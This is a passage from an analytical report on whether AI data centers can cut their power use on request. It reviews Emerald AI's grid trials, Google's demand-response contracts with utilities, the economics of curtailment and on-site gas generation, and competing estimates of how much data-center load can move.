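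### What counted as no harm

Emerald AI measured each job's throughput in training steps or tokens per second. A job passed if its average throughput loss stayed within the limit set by its label.

Under those limits, the four mixes could lose between 25% and 37.5% of their throughput without a single violation. These totals come from multiplying each job's nodes by the slowdown its label allowed. The 25% figure belongs to an evenly split mix in which 14 of the 32 nodes ran Flex 0 inference. Moderate power caps usually reduce speed by less than they reduce power, so even this mix could take a 25% power cut without a violation. If throughput was averaged over six hours, a Flex 3 job could stop completely for a three-hour event and still pass.

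The software still had to find a workable combination and keep to it for three hours, and a badly designed controller would have failed. But "zero violations" means only that jobs stayed within limits the experimenters had set. A developer who needed a training job finished that night would have labeled it as less flexible.

### Surprise signals and longer cuts

The London trial tested the software without the day's notice or the advance information about jobs that it had in Phoenix. The trial ran for five days in December 2025 at a new data center owned by the cloud company Nebius, using 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs that drew about 130 kW. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius published the results in *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (March 2026).

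A scheduler kept the cluster busy by picking at random from a list of fine-tuning jobs on models with up to 70 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, some jobs started and finished several times an hour. Conductor had no advance information about the jobs and had to learn during the trial how each kind responded to caps and pauses. In their June 2026 paper on the same trial, Williams and colleagues also list batch inference among the jobs and say that the software used the cluster's existing job priorities to decide which jobs to protect.

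National Grid and EPRI sent 22 requests through an online portal, some with no warning. The requests contained more than 200 power targets, which is probably why National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* counts more than 200 "grid events." The partners say the cluster met every target.

Some of the requests replayed real events. British electricity demand jumps when millions of people put the kettle on at half-time in a big football match. To offset a replay of one such surge, the cluster cut its power by 35% for half an hour and later by 25% for an hour. The request for a surprise 30% cut replayed the sudden loss of two power plants in August 2019, and the cluster made the cut in less than 40 seconds. A surprise 40% cut took about a minute. The white paper suggests that AI clusters could help stop the fall in grid frequency after such a failure, but that fall can begin within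 seconds, so 40 seconds seems rather slow. Williams and colleagues' comparison of the response with reserves and emergency demand response is easier to defend.

The longer requests were for cuts of 10% to 40% lasting two to ten hours, but the ten-hour cut that the partners illustrate was 10%. Emerald AI's presentation describes cuts of just over 30% that lasted two to three hours.

The partners' main figure for harm to computing jobs also comes from a ten-hour test, in which the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal throughput. Their text gives no figure for the lower-priority jobs, which absorbed most of the cut in power. Customers would want that figure when deciding whether to accept a cheaper, slower class of service.

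In March 2026, Emerald AI announced another trial in Hillsboro, Oregon, with Nvidia, EPRI and the utility Portland General Electric. The utility sent requests based on freezing rain, market prices and the record heat wave of June 2021. In the heat wave test, the cluster cut its power by at least 25% for six hours or more on three days in a row. In another test, it sustained its response to an emergency for 24 hours. According to Emerald AI's presentation, the cluster had 144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, which would draw about 195 kW at the London cluster's power per chip.

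The presentation also lists the transfer of inference requests from Ashburn to Chicago, and an earlier trial in Chicago on "shielded / unknown workloads." It gives no results for the earlier trial, which may be the most relevant one to a cloud company that can't see what its customers are running.

| Trial | Size | Depth of cut | Response time | Duration | Workload | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
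| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 A100 GPUs | 25% of GPU power | 15-minute ramp | 3 hours | Training, fine-tuning and inference | Every job within its label's limit (0 to 50% slower) |
| Chicago | 80 H100 GPUs | Not given | Not given | Not given | "Shielded / unknown" | Not given |
| London, December 2025 | 96 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, 130 kW | 10% to 40% | 30% in under 40 seconds, 40% in about a minute | Up to 10 hours | Mostly fine-tuning | Top-priority jobs kept 98.8% of throughput in a 10-hour test; no figure for the others |
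| Ashburn to Chicago | Two clusters of 80 H100 GPUs, 60 kW each | Ashburn GPUs limited to 375 W | 15-minute ramp | 3 hours | Inference requests from a benchmarking tool | First piece of an answer about 30 milliseconds later in Ashburn |
| Hillsboro, announced March 2026 | 144 GB300 GPUs | 20% to over 25% | Not given | Over 6 hours on three straight days; 24 hours in one test | "Production-grade" jobs defined by Nvidia | Not given |

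Sivaram did not name the sixth demonstration in September. It could be a pilot at an Nvidia data center in Santa Clara, California. Nvidia's *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity* describes the pilot as a newly announced project with the local utility, Silicon Valley Power. When the City of Santa Clara announced the pilot, its city manager was looking forward to the results.

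### Small clusters and small jobs

Emerald AI and its partners say in their London white paper that "130 kW is a pilot" and that the market needs hundreds of megawatts. The 1,000 MW data center from the earlier examples would be about 7,700 times as large as the pilot. The group expects the same control logic to work at that size, and thinks cooling will be the main complication because an operator has to coordinate it across thousands of GPUs. The Phoenix results give some support to the expectation about control logic, since the number of GPUs in a job made little difference to how much a power cap slowed it, but those jobs used at most 64 GPUs.

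A cloud data center with thousands of separate jobs might be easier to control than these clusters, since the starts and stops of individual jobs would tend to average out. A site that devotes most of its chips to one training run is harder to control, because the software could not choose among jobs as it did in Phoenix, where each mix contained at least six. No published trial has tested cutting the power use of a single run on more than a few dozen GPUs.

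The deepest cut in any trial with published measurements was 40%, which is less than some grid connections may require. According to the London white paper, a British customer with a flexible connection may have to give up as much as 100% of its demand during a fault. Anuja Ratnayake, who leads EPRI's work on emerging technologies, told Latitude Media that some grid planners wanted "more real, concrete field data" on whether a data center could go entirely offline. In Phoenix her team had access only to the computing jobs. She hoped to find at least two sites where it could also control cooling and backup power, so that a data center could drop off the grid completely while its computing continued. In such a test, much of the cut in grid demand would come from on-site resources.

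### Who chose the labels and who owns shares

Emerald AI accepts that some customers may not agree to slower service at a single site. Its technical solution is to move requests that can't wait to another region, as in the Ashburn test. The Phoenix paper also proposes letting customers choose their own flexibility level in return for a lower price or better access to chips. Their choices would replace the labels assigned by the experimenters with real preferences. None of the trials offered customers this choice, so the trials don't show how many would pick Flex 3 or what discount they would want.

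The people who ran the trials also stood to gain from their success. Ten of the Phoenix paper's 15 authors worked for Emerald AI. By June 2026, the company's listed advisers included Salt River Project's president, and its listed investors included Databricks' chief AI scientist and the chief executive of Weights & Biases, which supplied the Phoenix monitoring software. National Grid and Nvidia also own stakes in Emerald AI. *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that the company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.05 billion, roughly four times its reported value in February.

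In the London trial, National Grid and EPRI chose the timing and depth of the cuts without telling Emerald AI, and Nebius provided readings from its own power meters to check the chip data. EPRI has no reported stake in Emerald AI, although some of its utility partners want the idea to succeed. A 40% drop would be hard to fake under those conditions, so the power results deserve a good deal of confidence. The results on harm deserve less, because they depend on which jobs the partners ran, how they ranked them and which figures they published.

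Trials by competitors or universities would help, but there are few. *Joint test proves GPU-based workloads can be real-time grid resources*, a press release carried by Barchart, describes a test by the demand-response company CPower, the software company Bentaus and the server maker Supermicro. Their GPUs responded to signals from the California grid operator in under 20 milliseconds. That is much faster than any response in London, but it doesn't show how deep a cut the chips can sustain or for how long. DCFlex had ten demonstration sites when the Phoenix results came out, and some planned to test cooling and backup power. No results from a site without Emerald AI appear to have come out by December 2026.

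### Notice, repetition and long emergencies

The Phoenix cluster had a day's notice, which is realistic for a summer peak but not for a failed transformer. The London trial largely addressed this limitation, as its cluster handled four unannounced requests within ten hours, including two for an immediate cut.

The software's failure rate is harder to estimate. A system that failed 13% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of meeting 22 requests in a row, so the London record can't rule out a failure rate that high. Including the 33 Phoenix experiments lowers that figure to about 5%. Counting each of London's 200 power targets would lower it further, but many belonged to the same event, so they aren't separate tests. These estimates also hold only if future performance resembles that of a short trial watched closely by the vendor's engineers. A utility would want to know whether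 the software still cuts power on request in the third year of a contract, after several updates, in a week when every customer has a deadline.

Emerald AI's Oregon trial addressed the complaint that nobody had tested a long emergency. Its three days of cuts and 24-hour event are much closer to a real heat wave or cold spell than the three-hour test in Phoenix. Delayed work should also pile up most during long events. At a constant 25% cut, a cluster that slowed in proportion to its power would fall six hours behind in a day. Emerald AI's announcement shows that the cluster could hold the cut. The company says its software maximized performance under the power limits, but it gives no figures for lost throughput or late jobs, so the effect on the cluster's work is unknown.

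### The Manassas test

The first trial at close to commercial scale is planned for Manassas, Virginia, on a campus owned by the data center company Digital Realty. Nvidia will operate the facility, which OneStop ESG calls the Vera Rubin AI Research Factory and other announcements call the Aurora AI Factory or Nvidia's AI Factory Research Center. EPRI, the local utility Dominion Energy and PJM are to take part in the trial. The facility would have about 25,000 GPUs and use 96 MW, more than 700 times as much power as the London cluster. A 25% cut would reduce its demand by 24 MW.

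The opening is behind schedule. The partners planned to open the project in the first half of 2026 when they presented it in October 2025, according to S&P Global (2025). A few days later, Digital Realty (2025) described its campus as the home of the research center. By June 2026, Emerald AI expected a launch in the second half of the year, and in September Sivaram wrote that the partners would turn it on "later this year." As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the site had opened and no results had appeared, so the evidence from field trials was much the same as at AEMA's launch.

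Results from Manassas could show whether cooling power falls along with computing power, how much a cut in GPU power reduces the power measured at the utility's meter, and whether the software can control thousands of chips as precisely as it controlled 96. They may show less about whether customers would accept delays, because Nvidia operates the site as a research center and will probably run mostly its own work there. Nvidia has good reasons to put up with delays that a company renting the chips might not accept.

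## What companies have promised, and what a cut costs them

In the field trials, the experimenters decided how much delay was acceptable for each job. A company that signs a contract with a utility makes that decision about its own work, and may lose money if it misjudges. Google has made the largest known commitment of this kind. In March 2026, it announced that its long-term contracts with five American utilities included 1 gigawatt (GW) of demand response.

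### Google's gigawatt

The five utilities are Indiana Michigan Power (I&M), the Tennessee Valley Authority, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy, according to *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026). Terrell, Google's head of advanced energy, writes that the company can "limit or shift a portion of" its data centers' machine-learning work, so the promise covers both slower computing and load shifting. Machine learning includes both training and inference, and Terrell doesn't say how much of either Google would cut. New Project Media's *Google to provide demand response services on machine learning* describes the work at the Indiana site as non-urgent. Terrell also cautions that only certain locations will have this capability, and that any one data center's flexibility is limited.

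He doesn't break the gigawatt down by site, and he gives no yearly limit on hours and no price. The total also includes a 1 GW data center planned for Van Buren Township, Michigan, under contracts with DTE. Google was still evaluating that site in March 2026, Planet Detroit (2026) reported. Particle News, a news aggregator, puts the project's demand response at 350 MW. If that is right, more than a third of the total depends on a data center Google had not yet built.

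At least two of the five contracts also lacked regulators' approval when Google announced them. The Indiana contract took effect only in late April. In June, Michigan's attorney general was still arguing that the DTE terms did too little to keep costs off residential customers' bills (*AG Nessel Files Testimony to Protect Ratepayers in Google Data Center Proposal*, 2026).

The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026) approves I&M's contract for Google's Fort Wayne data center and describes two programs for cutting the site's power use. Under one, I&M can call for cuts at its own discretion, with advance notice and within a limit on interruptions. Under the other, it can call for cuts in an emergency on the PJM grid. Google receives bill credits, pays penalties if it fails to make the cuts, and may not sell its flexibility through anyone else's program.

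The size of the cut is confidential. Dan Mellinger, an engineer who testified for a consumer group that had the unredacted contract, said the cut was only a small percentage of the site's load. Google would still add substantially to I&M's peak demand while cutting. But he called the multi-year commitment a commendable precedent, and the group supported the contract with conditions.

The commission found that the contract would "meaningfully reduce" I&M's long-term need for generation. But that finding covers both the discretionary cuts and Google's promise to secure generating capacity and transfer it to I&M. I&M acknowledged that it had not calculated what the cuts alone would save. The order is therefore weak evidence that slowing computing can replace power plants.

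I&M also kept the site's total load, the length of the contract and the formula for Google's credits confidential. The commissioners found its reasons inadequate and opened a separate proceeding on the secrecy, but left the terms sealed in the meantime. I&M agreed to tell the commission, also confidentially, how often and for how long it cuts Google's power. Unless the proceeding changes this, the public won't learn how Google performs in a real shortage, which would be better evidence than any of the trials.

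### Google's more cautious comments to MISO

Less than a month before the announcement, Google described its flexibility more cautiously to the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States. Google submitted these comments on 23 February for a consultation on connecting large customers. According to the summary in *Your Flexible Load Still Has a Day Job* (Barnard, 2026), Google called flexibility a finite resource that grid operators should use sparingly, mainly in emergencies and just before them. Google said some training could move to another time or place, but interactive services had to stay available and fast.

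Barnard considers the two statements consistent, and they are, because a gigawatt is the size of the cut and "sparingly" describes how often it happens. Google's position is also ordinary for the region. According to FERC, the federal energy regulator, nearly 95% of the demand-side resources in MISO take part only as emergency resources. Customers who promise cuts there also have reason to be careful, since FERC approved tougher penalties in October 2026 for those who fail to deliver (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves tougher MISO penalties for nonperforming demand-side resources*).

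Terrell argues that demand response lets utilities build fewer plants and lines. Forty hours of cuts a year might be enough to avoid that construction when a region has one flexible data center, but would not be enough with five. As more are added, Google will at some point be unable to keep its cuts rare and still help the region avoid a great deal of construction.

The Indiana contract goes further than the MISO comments because it lets I&M call for cuts outside emergencies. DTE, which is in MISO, has described the Michigan demand response as a way to reduce load on high-demand days, and most such days are not emergencies. Barnard's reading is probably right if the contracts allow only a few dozen hours of cuts a year, but the number of hours allowed is among the terms that Google and its utilities have not made public.

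### Other developers and their landlords

Among the companies best known for their AI models, only Google and Anthropic were on AEMA's launch list. Anthropic has not published how much demand it would cut. As of December 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta do not appear to have publicly committed to cutting a stated amount of computing either. This doesn't prove that they have refused, because utilities often keep special contracts confidential. Almost nothing would be known about Google's terms if it had not announced them.

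OpenAI's case shows that a data center can be formally obliged to give up power even if its computing jobs aren't prepared for cuts. OpenAI and Oracle are behind a planned data center of about 1.4 GW in Saline Township, Michigan, and state regulators approved DTE's contracts for it in December 2025. If DTE has to disconnect customers to prevent a grid collapse, it will cut the data center's power before anyone else's, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission (2025). Michigan has had no forced disconnection for lack of generation since MISO's market began, so DTE may never use this clause during the contract's minimum term of 19 years. The clause also gives OpenAI little reason to prepare its jobs for frequent, partial cuts.

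Green Chile Ventures, which plans to lease and operate the site, signed those contracts, according to a hearing notice from the Michigan Public Service Commission. Such arrangements are common in the industry and complicate any promise to slow computing. A landlord typically controls the building, the cooling and the backup power. The tenant controls the chips, and if the tenant is a cloud company, its own customers choose the jobs. A landlord can therefore offer to cut the site's grid use with batteries and generators without asking its tenants, but it can offer compute flexibility only if its leases require them to cooperate.

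Suppose a landlord has promised to cut the 1,000 MW data center's draw by 250 MW, and four tenants use 250 MW each. If all four cooperate, each has to cut its use by a quarter. If one refuses, the other three have to cut theirs by a third. If two refuse, the remaining two have to cut theirs by half, which is deeper than any cut in the published trials. The landlord would be responsible to the utility for the full 250 MW cut in each case.

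In Indiana, Mellinger wanted regulators to require similar demand-response terms from every new large customer, but a witness for the utility, I&M, objected that some future customers might be unable to meet them. Google owns its data centers, runs its own scheduling software and has large amounts of its own work to postpone, while a data center landlord may lack these advantages.

Everyone else still has no standard contract to sign. In *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, Trabish (2026) reported in June that large technology companies wanted power and utilities wanted to connect them, but both were still looking for common operating guidelines.

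### What a megawatt-hour of lost computing costs

Google's price is secret, so this comparison of costs and payments assumes that a GPU rents for $3 an hour and that a utility pays $300 a day for each megawatt a customer stands ready to cut. Both are illustrative round numbers, and the results below change in proportion to them.

The London trial's cluster drew about 1.35 kW per GPU. At that rate, 1 MWh runs one GPU for about 740 hours, which would bring in about $2,200 of rent. The planned Manassas facility would use 3.84 kW per GPU, probably because its chips are newer and the figure includes cooling and other equipment. There, 1 MWh would run one GPU for about 260 hours, which would bring in $780. The $780 estimate is probably too low, because newer chips rent for more.

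The electricity is cheap by comparison. Even at $100 per MWh, an operator that cuts its use saves at most an eighth of the rent it loses, and it saves nothing if it runs the postponed work later. A program that pays only the market price of the energy would therefore be a bad deal for an operator that could otherwise rent out those chips. A data center company can therefore have good reason to buy cuts from other electricity customers. Google's 100 MW contract with Voltus, for instance, relies on customers who probably lose much less money for each megawatt-hour they give up.

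Customers receive payments for standing ready even if the utility never calls for a cut. At $300 a day, a customer earns $109,500 a year per megawatt. If the utility calls for 40 hours of cuts, that is about $2,700 for each megawatt-hour the customer gives up, which is more than the $2,200 of lost rent. The payment falls to about $1,400 per megawatt-hour at 80 hours and less than $500 at 225 hours. The operator breaks even at about 50 hours of cuts a year on the London figures and about 140 hours on the Manassas figures.

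This arithmetic may explain much of Google's caution in its comments to MISO. Each hour of curtailment adds to the cost but not to the payment, so an operator profits most by promising a large cut that the utility seldom uses. The flat payment is a simplification, since New Project Media reports that Google's credits in Indiana depend on how much it actually curtails. Payments may also rise as the grid tightens. MISO's *Planning Resource Auction Results for Planning Year 2025-26* (2025) reported that auction prices reflected a shrinking surplus of capacity, which should raise payments for dependable cuts.

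Rental prices may overstate the loss, because postponed batch jobs can still meet their deadlines and a developer's own training run earns no rent. But if the site is full all year, someone would have paid for every hour of computing it gives up.

### What an earlier connection is worth

Most developers probably care less about the payment than about when they get power. Muthiah and Parmar (2026), who work for the consultancy ICF, write in *How load flexibility buys time for America's data center boom* that where supply is tight, a new site increasingly has to bring its own power or flexibility.

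ICF estimates 80 hours of cuts a year. If each cut lowers a site's power use by 25%, the site loses the equivalent of 20 hours at full load, or 0.23% of the year. If the agreement lets the site connect one year earlier, it gains up to 8,760 hours. Over a 20-year contract, the cuts add up to 400 full-load hours, so connecting 17 days earlier would make up for them.

Utilities can ask for much more than this. *Large Load Flexibility* (Frick and Holecek, 2025) describes a mandatory rate at Idaho Power for customers it classes as speculative high-density loads. With two hours' notice, the utility can disconnect them remotely on summer weekdays between 1 and 11 p.m., for up to 10 hours at a time and 225 hours a year. Entergy Arkansas, one of Google's five utilities, has a rate for dense loads that allows 10 to 20 interruptions a year, depending on how much notice customers get. Google's contract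 there may have different terms.

The table shows how the comparison changes with the terms, assuming that computing falls in proportion to the power drawn from the grid.

| Cuts each year | Full-load hours lost per year | Share of the year | Lost over 20 years | Head start that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours at 25% | 20 | 0.23% | 400 hours | 17 days |
| 80 hours at 100% | 80 | 0.91% | 1,600 hours | 67 days |
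| 225 hours at 25% | 56 | 0.64% | 1,125 hours | 47 days |
| 225 hours at 100% | 225 | 2.6% | 4,500 hours | 188 days |

By this measure, even Idaho Power's maximum would be worth accepting to connect one year sooner. Moderate errors in the price of a GPU-hour hardly matter, because the comparison strongly favors flexibility and the same price applies to the hours lost and the hours gained.

This comparison overstates the value of connecting early because it counts the extra year's revenue but not its costs. During a cut, the operator loses revenue and still pays for its chips, building and staff, but it has to pay those costs in the extra year too. If profit is a fifth of revenue, the extra year is worth about 1,750 hours of revenue instead of 8,760. That is still more than four times the loss from 20 years of 25% cuts at 80 hours a year, but much less than the loss from Idaho Power's maximum.

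The extra year is also worth less if the chips aren't ready, or if they would otherwise have been running somewhere else. In the filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it secures data center space early and delays the larger spending on chips until it knows what it needs (Hong, 2026, *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*). A developer with that strategy might leave part of an early connection unused for months.

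Counting full-load hours leaves out some of the harm a cut can do. With power capping alone, the earlier estimates for a 1,000 MW site imply that a 25% cut slows the chips by roughly 29%, so 80 hours of cuts would lose the equivalent of 23 full-load hours instead of 20. Pauses add restart time. These corrections are small, but the losses from penalties and missed deadlines may be large. A cloud provider that promises 99.9% availability can have less than nine hours of downtime a year before it owes its customers compensation. A single 10-hour interruption under Idaho Power's rate would break that promise unless the provider could move the work elsewhere. A developer that misses a launch date because a cut stopped its training run in the final week could also lose far more than the rent on its chips.

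Costs of this kind probably rise faster than the depth of the cut. An operator making a 25% cut can choose the jobs that matter least, but one making a 100% cut has to stop everything, including work it promised never to interrupt. A company could therefore accept the first row of the table and refuse the last, even though both seem worth a year's head start by a simple count of hours.

### Gas generators

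Some companies are instead buying their own power supply. In the largest known purchase of generating equipment by an AI company, Anthropic committed $3.4 billion to 1.7 GW of natural gas generators. It took over orders that OnePWR Solutions, a Texas equipment supplier, had placed with Caterpillar, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). The deal became public only after AEMA's launch. In late September, OnePWR's financial adviser identified the buyer only as a "frontier AI lab," and the Financial Times named Anthropic in November. Hong reports that the generators should be available within two years.

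Other developers are avoiding the grid. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026), published eight days before the launch, cites reports that Amazon was developing a 7.6 GW gas-powered site in West Texas with no grid connection, and that Microsoft and Chevron were developing a similar site of roughly 2 GW about 30 miles away. Pomerantz, a critic of the utilities, argues that governments should offer such companies faster grid access on terms that benefit other customers.

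Google has looked for ways to combine the two. A week before the launch, it supported a MISO proposal to speed up reviews of power plants that supply large customers at the same substation, according to Howland (2026) in *Google, Xcel, others back MISO’s ‘zero injection’ large-load proposal*.

Anthropic's purchase of gas generators works out at about $2 million per megawatt, including engineering and construction services. If the generators ran for only 80 hours a year, to cover requests for cuts, and lasted 15 years, the equipment would cost about $1,700 per megawatt-hour (MWh), before fuel and interest. That falls between the two estimates of lost rent, so a company worried only about rare cuts could reasonably choose either to buy generators or to slow its models. If the generators run around the clock, the same cost falls to about $15 per MWh. The purchase therefore makes much more sense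 as a main source of power than as backup for rare cuts, and its price doesn't support the conclusion that Anthropic would rather burn gas than slow its models.

Anthropic told investors in an SEC filing that limited access to power could hold back its expansion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026). It had committed about $900.9 billion to computing and infrastructure over the coming decades. The generators cost about 0.4% of that amount, which is a small expense if they let chips start running months earlier.

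On-site gas has its own constraints. Anthropic will bear the fuel costs at some of its planned gas-powered sites, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026). The company also warned investors that on-site generation is feasible only in some jurisdictions, and that data centers would increasingly compete for the same gas and pipelines. A site that needs two years to get its generators still has to wait for power, although the wait may be shorter.

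It is hard to tell from the deal whether Anthropic would slow its computing if a utility asked. If the generators stand beside a data center with a grid connection, Anthropic could start them and cut its grid use by the full amount requested, without slowing any jobs. If they supply a site with no grid connection, no utility will ask for a cut. Anthropic might still slow some training there when a generator breaks down, because that could be cheaper than keeping a spare, but nobody outside the company would see it.

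## Estimates of how much data center work can move

Google does not disclose how deep its contracted cuts are, and the published trials used a few hundred chips at most. Analysts therefore base national and global estimates on the kinds of work data centers run and how much of it could wait or be done elsewhere. The results range from 3% of data center capacity to more than data centers' entire demand.

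### Ember's 3%

In the lowest estimate, published on 29 October 2026, the energy think tank Ember put the share of the world's data center capacity that will be able to take part in load shifting by 2030 at only about 3%. Ember's *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention* attributes this to the mix of work. Ember expects about 87% of capacity in 2030 to run cloud services, companies' ordinary software (enterprise IT) and AI inference, all of which must respond to users immediately. Training is easier to shift but takes up the smallest share of capacity. Ember also found that load shifting would lower peak demand by less than 0.6% in seven of the nine markets it studied in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

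Ember's *Data centres for grids* takes its assumptions from earlier literature because data on what data centers run are scarce. Ember also published a calculator that shows the effect on peak demand under different assumptions. The result depends mainly on how much capacity is used for training, how many training sites take part, and how much those sites cut their power use.

If training is the remaining 13% of capacity and accounts for all the work that can move, then the published figure of 3% of all capacity is about 23% of training capacity. Every training site could cut by 23%, or half of them could cut by 46%. The Phoenix trial achieved a 25% cut, so Ember doesn't seem to have assumed that training is unusually inflexible. Its estimate is low because training has a small share of capacity and almost none of the other work is treated as movable.

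Ireland is a useful case for working through the effect on peak demand. Ember expects data centers' share of the Irish peak to rise from 19% to 24% by 2030, according to EcoPortal's *Ember advierte que la capacidad global de los centros de datos* (2026). With the global mix of work, the cut as a share of peak demand would be

0.24 × 0.13 × 0.23 ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7%. Out of every 1,000 MW of Irish peak demand, data centers would draw 240 MW, training would account for 31 MW of that, and operators could shift about 7 MW. The same calculation gives 0.75% for Malaysia, where Ember expects data centers' share of the peak to jump from 2% to 25%. A market where data centers make up less than a fifth of the peak comes out below 0.6%, so Ireland and Malaysia may be the two exceptions among the nine. The real figures also depend on how much training each country hosts, which could be far from the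 global average.

If data centers could shift half their load instead of 3%, Ireland's peak electricity demand would fall by 12%.

### Why other estimates are higher

The 50% figure comes from the REA, a British trade body for renewable energy. In the 2026 explainer *The grid’s new best friend*, the REA's Data Centre Coalition describes modern data centers as "readily able to flex around 50% of loads." It puts the resulting gain for the UK at 1.6 to 3.3 GW by 2035, citing the consultancy ECA.

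The explainer also cites a forecast that British data centers will use 33 terawatt-hours in 2035, an average draw of about 3.8 GW. Half of that is 1.9 GW, near the bottom of the range. The top of the range is 88% of the average draw, so it must be based on more data centers than the forecast, or on much higher use when the grid is short. REA cites no test or survey to support the 50% and doesn't say how long a cut could last. It discusses delayed training, on-site batteries and generators together, so the figure probably covers every kind of power flexibility.

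An estimate for Europe also mixes computing with on-site resources. In April, Agora Energiewende (2026), a German think tank, and the consultancy Deloitte proposed requiring data centers to be flexible for 120 hours a year, through load shifting and backup such as batteries. Agora Energiewende calculates that this would affect 0.6% of the data centers' yearly electricity use, in about 1.5% of the hours in the year. Data centers would therefore have to cut their draw by an average of 40% in those hours (0.6 divided by 1.5). This 0.6% is a different measure from Ember's, which is a share of a whole market's peak demand. In a more ambitious scenario, operators adjust the timing of roughly 20% of their yearly load.

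The MIT Climate Policy Center's *Data Centers and the Grid* (June 2026) uses a still higher number, and calls flexibility "modest" when 60% of the workload can move by up to 12 hours. The 60% is an input to a power-system model, chosen to learn what that much flexibility would be worth, and not a finding about what operators can do.

According to a companion brief by MIT CPC (2026), data centers run at about 80% utilization, which leaves about 20% of their capacity for grid flexibility. A site that draws 800 of its 1,000 MW can't help the grid by switching off the 200 MW it isn't using, but it can use that capacity later to catch up on postponed work. If it postpones 250 MW of work for four hours, it has 1,000 MWh of work to make up, which the spare 200 MW would clear in five hours. Spare capacity at a second site can also take rerouted work.

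The highest estimate is 16.9 GW of flexibility in five markets, which is more than 100% of the power that data centers there were expected to need. The trade magazine Intelligent Data Centres reported this figure from an older study, which counted backup generators, backup batteries, load shifting, and the uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) that keep servers running until the generators start. A 1,000 MW site with 1,000 MW of generators and a 1,000 MW UPS has 2,000 MW of equipment, but it can lower its grid draw by only 1,000 MW unless it sends power back to the grid.

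| Estimate | What it counts | Share of what | How long | Batteries and generators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ember: 3% | Work moved to other hours or places | World data center capacity in 2030 | Peak events | No |
| REA: around 50% | Any flexibility at modern sites | Data center load | Not given | Apparently yes |
| Agora Energiewende: 0.6% | A proposed requirement | Data centers' yearly electricity use | About 120 hours a year | Yes |
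| Agora Energiewende: about 20% | All available methods | Data centers' yearly electricity use | Spread over the year | Yes |
| MIT CPC: 60% | Work moved in time (a model input) | Data center workload | Up to 12 hours | No |
| MIT CPC: about 20% | Capacity not in use | Data center capacity | Not applicable | No |
| Intelligent Data Centres: over 100% | Load shifting plus all backup equipment | Data centers' expected demand | Minutes for a UPS, longer for generators | Yes |

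### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Much of the gap between Ember's 3% and REA's 50% can be explained by the type of site and the use of a battery. At the 1,000 MW data center from the earlier examples, Ember's global average would allow 30 MW to be shifted. If the site only runs training, the 23% implied by Ember's own numbers raises this by 200 MW, to 230 MW. With a 270 MW battery as well, the operator could cut grid draw by 500 MW, matching REA's 50%, until the battery is empty.

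The estimated saving also depends on whether it is measured against capacity or actual draw. ECA, as quoted by REA, found that data centers may operate over 80% of the time when training models but only about 40% when used for inference. If those rates apply to 1,000 MW of capacity with Ember's mix, and all work other than training is treated like inference, training would draw 104 MW and everything else 348 MW. A 25% cut in training would then save 26 MW, which is 2.6% of capacity (Ember's 3% after rounding) but 5.8% of the power the sites draw. Only the power they draw adds to the load on the grid, so using the 5.8% figure in the Irish example would double the effect to about 1.4% of the peak.

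Ember and REA still disagree about cloud services and inference. Ember's assumptions give a cut close to zero for a cloud site without batteries. REA's statement makes no exception for such sites and provides no evidence about them. Because Ember puts 87% of capacity in this group, even a small change in the assumption would alter the total more than refining the training figures would.

Better data would resolve some of the disagreement among these estimates. *Grid Integration of Large Loads* (Matevosyan and Mai, 2026), a June report for a nonprofit group of grid engineers, reports that utilities and grid operators often lack standardized, detailed information about large customers' capabilities, including their flexibility. Planners use assumptions or stand-in models instead. An estimate made this way, whether 3% or 50%, can't be much more accurate than the assumptions or models behind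 it.

### Whether the 3% applies to a new AI site

AEMA wants faster connections for new AI data centers, but Ember's global average also covers data centers run by banks, web hosts and cloud providers. The average is useful for estimating how much load shifting could help the world's grids in 2030, but it is of little use to a utility deciding whether to connect a particular training campus.

Ember examined two very large Texas sites, Stargate Abilene and Comanche Circle, with a combined capacity of 5.6 GW. At usual rates of use, load shifting there would free about 0.55 GW, according to EcoPortal's *La autogeneración de energía en centros de datos reducirá un 2 %* (2026). That is about 10% of their capacity, more than three times the global figure. If the implied 23% applied to the full 5.6 GW, load shifting would free 1.3 GW, so Ember seems to have assumed that the sites run well below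 full power or that some of their work can't move.

The three American markets are Texas, California and New York. This leaves out Virginia, where data centers use about 25% of the electricity, according to figures in *Characterisation and Quantification of Data Centre Flexibility for Power System Support* (2025).

Some inference can also be delayed. The 87% combines inference with cloud services and enterprise IT, so it doesn't show how AI computing divides between training and inference. That split greatly affects how much work AI sites can move. As an illustration, if AI takes up half of all capacity in 2030, Ember's 13% for training would leave 37% for inference, and training would be about a quarter of AI computing. If AI takes up only 30%, training would be more than two-fifths of it.

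Suppose inference uses 37% of capacity, and a fifth of that is batch work or background agents that nobody is watching. Pausing all of that work would save about 6% of total capacity, after allowing for the power that idle chips still draw. Adding this to Ember's 3% would triple the movable share to 9%, and raise the Irish figure from 0.7% to a little over 2% of the peak. Nobody outside the companies knows whether a fifth is realistic. The estimate depends heavily on this share, which companies could publish but so far haven't.

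Ember also defines load shifting as moving work to other hours or other places, and it treats inference as hard to move either way. The Ashburn test showed that software can reroute some inference with little delay, but according to slides from the Asia Clean Energy Forum's *Easing Data Centre Integration in Europe* (June 2026), moving work between places is mostly an option for very large companies that run many data centers. A company with a single site, or a landlord whose tenants control the chips, cannot move work this way.

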